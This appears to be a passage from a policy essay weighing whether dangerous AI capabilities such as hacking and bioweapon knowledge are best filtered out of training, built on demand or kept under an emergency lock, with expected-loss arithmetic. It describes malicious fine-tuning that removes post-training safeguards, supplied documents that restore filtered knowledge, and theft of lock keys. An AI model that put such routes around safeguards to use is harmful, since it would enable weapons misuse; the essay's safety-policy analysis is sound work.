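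Dershowitz's premise that officials will torture anyway assumes that they are able to. Torture needs no special equipment, so a ban can't remove the ability. A developer, however, can keep hacking skill out of its own models. Defenders may then turn to another developer's model, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, and a court or panel would have no log of what they did. An official lock with good records might be better than leaving the skill out.

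Strict rules for unlocking a capability don't stop someone from stealing it, so the case for a lock is only partly settled even if written exceptions do restrain officials.

### What AI companies have written

Anthropic has at different times written both an emergency exception and a set of limits without exceptions. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, listed the safety measures the company would require before it developed or released more powerful models. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening these restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

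This is accommodation with some of Gross's openness added. But it concerned the company's limits on its own work, not a locked ability that hospitals or laboratories could call on. Under a different exception in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic's extra contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 8, 2026, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors but no section devoted to emergencies.

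Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It mostly relies on Claude's judgement, but it also sets a few "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Claude should hold to these limits even against an argument that seems compelling, though it can grant that the argument is plausible.

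Anthropic explained that such rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but admitted that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. A real emergency might be one of those situations. The company evidently thinks they are rare enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify the occasional bad result.

In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, contained rules that neither developers nor users could override. It prohibited using the models to help create biological, nuclear or cyber weapons.

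Firm limits of this kind are compatible with an emergency lock. Claims of an emergency are easy to fake, so it makes sense to train a model to ignore even moving ones. People outside the conversation can still decide to run a different model. When Anthropic published its constitution, it said that the document covers general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

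### How well can developers leave a capability out?

The best public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which models trained on filtered data resisted heavy malicious fine-tuning. Software checks every training document against a list of terms common in papers on biological threats, and more than 90% of documents pass at once. Those with two or more listed terms are either screened by a small classifier or all discarded. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

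The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. On one test of biothreat knowledge, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models over 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had typically failed within a few hundred.

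The result has limits besides the small size of the models. The tests used written questions to measure knowledge, not anyone's ability to make a weapon. The filtered models also did well on 1,000 questions when each came with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

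#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skill seems to be much harder to leave out. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly three trillion weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training, although nobody was deliberately training it to hack. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

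Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, and asked it to write exploits that would run code of its choice. The model had three attempts at each flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
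| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

These figures come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the model still completed 81% of the tasks, so the capability was far from left out.

Moonshot had a more modest aim. It says it didn't want open models to extend the limits of what anyone could do, and by its own count a rival open model was already better at exploits. The experiment is also a weak test of filtering in general. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with additional training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security before the removal began.

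The released model is still good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. So by November, anyone with enough computing power could use an ability that Anthropic had given only to selected customers in June, even though the released model's developer had tried to reduce it.

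O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, which may explain the difference between the two cases. Facts about particular viruses fit that description, but hacking skill overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Leaving out biological knowledge therefore looks feasible, while leaving out hacking may make the model worse at coding.

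### Could a developer build it in time?

The value of building on demand depends on how long the work takes and how long the emergency lasts. If harm builds up evenly over D days and the capability is ready after d days, it can prevent at most this share of the harm:

1 − d / D

If a developer needs two days to build the capability during a four-day intrusion, the capability is available for half of the intrusion. If building it takes two weeks during a 300-day outbreak, it is available for about 95% of the outbreak. Some attacks do most of their damage in the first hours, so in those cases these percentages overstate the benefit of building the capability when needed.

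There is little direct evidence about how fast a developer could build the capability when needed. An attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their own models gives a rough idea. Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and the filtered models still resisted. A large company could use thousands of chips, but its model might also be hundreds of times bigger. Data may be a bigger obstacle than money. O'Brien and colleagues' dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the material was fairly harmless. Genuinely dangerous data may be much harder to obtain, so a developer would have to collect it in advance.

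The models' success with supplied documents suggests a faster method. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the provider of a hosted model could train it without dangerous knowledge and connect it to a library of such knowledge only for trusted users. An emergency scheme would connect the library only in a crisis, which would take seconds. Thieves who copied the model would get no dangerous knowledge with it.

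This approach is attractive for biology, where much of what a laboratory lacks may be information. It is less useful for skills that take practice. Planning a response to an outbreak from hundreds of papers is also far harder than answering a multiple-choice question from an abstract. And anyone who stole the library could use it with any other capable model, or read it themselves.

### Whom does withholding delay?

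Both leaving out and locking assume that withholding a capability keeps it from attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, tests this assumption with a mathematical model of a company deciding whether to publish a dangerous model's weights. If the company withholds them, attackers and defenders look for substitutes, such as a stolen copy or a foreign open-weight model. Each group finds one at a constant average rate, λ, so the chance that it still has none after t years is

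e<sup>−λt</sup>

In the illustrative starting case, λ, the yearly rate at which people obtain a substitute, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year of withholding, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. Publication would have given these people something new, so withholding has delayed a larger share of the defenders. The result reverses with rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, when withholding delays 82% of the attackers and 22% of the defenders.

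Faster attackers don't by themselves make publication the better policy. Amateurs who would never have found a substitute gain almost the whole capability when a company publishes it, and nobody can recall the copies. Commey added these costs and compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Best in this share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
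| Give selected defenders a head start, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep access under the provider's control | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and they aren't the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Its share was 2.5% in the cases with the least misuse by amateurs and 38.2% in those with the most. The useful part of the model is its list of things to measure, above all how quickly each group can find a substitute.

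A head start may also give defenders less time than it seems to, because it helps only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of working.

Commey doesn't consider an emergency lock, which is stricter than controlled access. If a hostile state already has an equally good capability, the lock doesn't stop that state and makes its victims wait for access. The lock can still keep the capability from criminals who have no other source.

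How long a locked model stays useful depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI (the UK institute) estimated this lag at four to seven months for hacking, and its later results suggest that the lag has broadly held. If there is a 2% chance each year of an emergency that needs the locked model, the chance that one happens before open-weight models catch up is only about 1%. To stay ahead, the keepers would have to replace the locked model with a stronger one about twice a year and test each replacement.

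### Comparing the expected losses

A simple calculation shows how safe a lock would have to be. Keep the 2% yearly chance of an emergency, and suppose that the unlock works 80% of the time and then averts 100 units of harm. Each wrongful unlock causes a loss of 200 units. If w is the expected number of wrongful unlocks a year, then

yearly benefit of locking = 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 − 200w = 1.6 − 200w

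Leaving the capability out has zero benefit by this measure. Locking it is better only if w is below 1.6 / 200, or 0.8% a year. That is an average of less than one wrongful unlock every 125 years.

Now suppose that building on demand would avert half of the harm. It is worth 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit a year before its own risks, so locking is ahead by only 0.6 units. The extra risk that comes with locking must then stay below 0.6 / 200, or 0.3% a year. In general, the limit is

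p(r − b)B / L

Here p is the yearly chance of an emergency, r the chance that the unlock works, b the share of the harm that the alternative averts, B the harm at stake, and L the loss from a wrongful unlock. If the alternative is to leave the capability out, b is zero. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Limit on wrongful unlocks if the alternative is leaving out | Limit on extra risk if the alternative is building |
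| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Emergency chance of 20% a year | 8% | 3% |
| Emergency chance of 0.2% a year | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Unlock works 50% of the time | 0.5% | 0% |
| Other tools already avert half of the harm | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Wrongful unlock costs 2,000 units | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Building averts 75% of the harm | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Building averts 10% of the harm | 0.8% | 0.7% |

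The last column depends mostly on the gap between r and b. Spending money on faster building therefore weakens the case for a lock, as does doubt about whether an untested lock will open.

#### Can a lock stay within the limit?

Three of the risks can be roughly estimated. Theft of a three-of-five key adds 0.12% a year if the holders are independent and each has a 5% yearly chance of being compromised. A yearly full test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident adds 0.1%. False emergencies would add about 0.3% if they made up 13% of declared emergencies, the share of governments' declarations that Bjørnskov and colleagues found unlawful.

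The total is 0.52% a year, below 0.8%. The remaining 0.28% has to cover all other risks, such as a dishonest engineer or a thief who copies the module while it is running. False declarations could also trigger a build, so a fair comparison with building on demand leaves them out. Without them, the extra risk is 0.22%, below the limit of 0.3%.

One weakness is enough to break either limit. A flaw in the phones that all the key holders use would raise the risk of theft to about 2%. Monthly full tests would add 1.2% instead of 0.1%, but testing less often would make the unlock less reliable.

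Locking is much harder to justify for biological capabilities. Suppose a wrongful unlock does 20,000 units of harm, because a leaked design could start a pandemic. Suppose also that building takes two weeks of a 300-day outbreak and works as reliably as the lock. Building then averts about 76% of the outbreak's harm and locking 80%, so locking is worthwhile only if it adds a risk of wrongful unlock of no more than about one in 270,000 a year, and no plausible lock is that safe. The case for a lock is better for hacking, because the developer may be unable to leave the capability out cleanly, and most of an attack could be over before a two-day build finished. But the locked model would have to stay well ahead of the open ones.

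#### Which inputs are unknown

Nobody has a good estimate of how often an emergency would require the locked capability. Counting all serious cyberattacks or outbreaks would give too high a number, because most of them wouldn't require it. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, wouldn't count, because an open-weight model was enough. The harm averted is also uncertain, because it is only the difference between what the locked model achieves and what defenders would have managed without it.

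The loss from a wrongful unlock is harder still to estimate, because rare disasters can dominate the average. Suppose 99 wrongful unlocks in 100 each cause a loss of 100 units and the other causes a loss of 10,100. The average is 200 units, as in the starting case. If the disaster happened five times in 100 instead, the average would be 600, and the limit would fall from 0.8% to 0.27%. An expert could easily confuse a 1% chance with a 5% chance. Averages also don't show who benefits and who is harmed. The hospitals that benefit may be in different countries from the people harmed by a leaked exploit.

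Drills can improve the estimate of how often the unlock works, but the rate of wrongful unlocks is almost impossible to measure directly. By the rule of three, keepers would need about 375 years without a known wrongful unlock to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.8% a year. Ten companies with similar locks could pool their records and reach the same confidence in about 38 years, if they noticed every wrongful unlock and reported it honestly.
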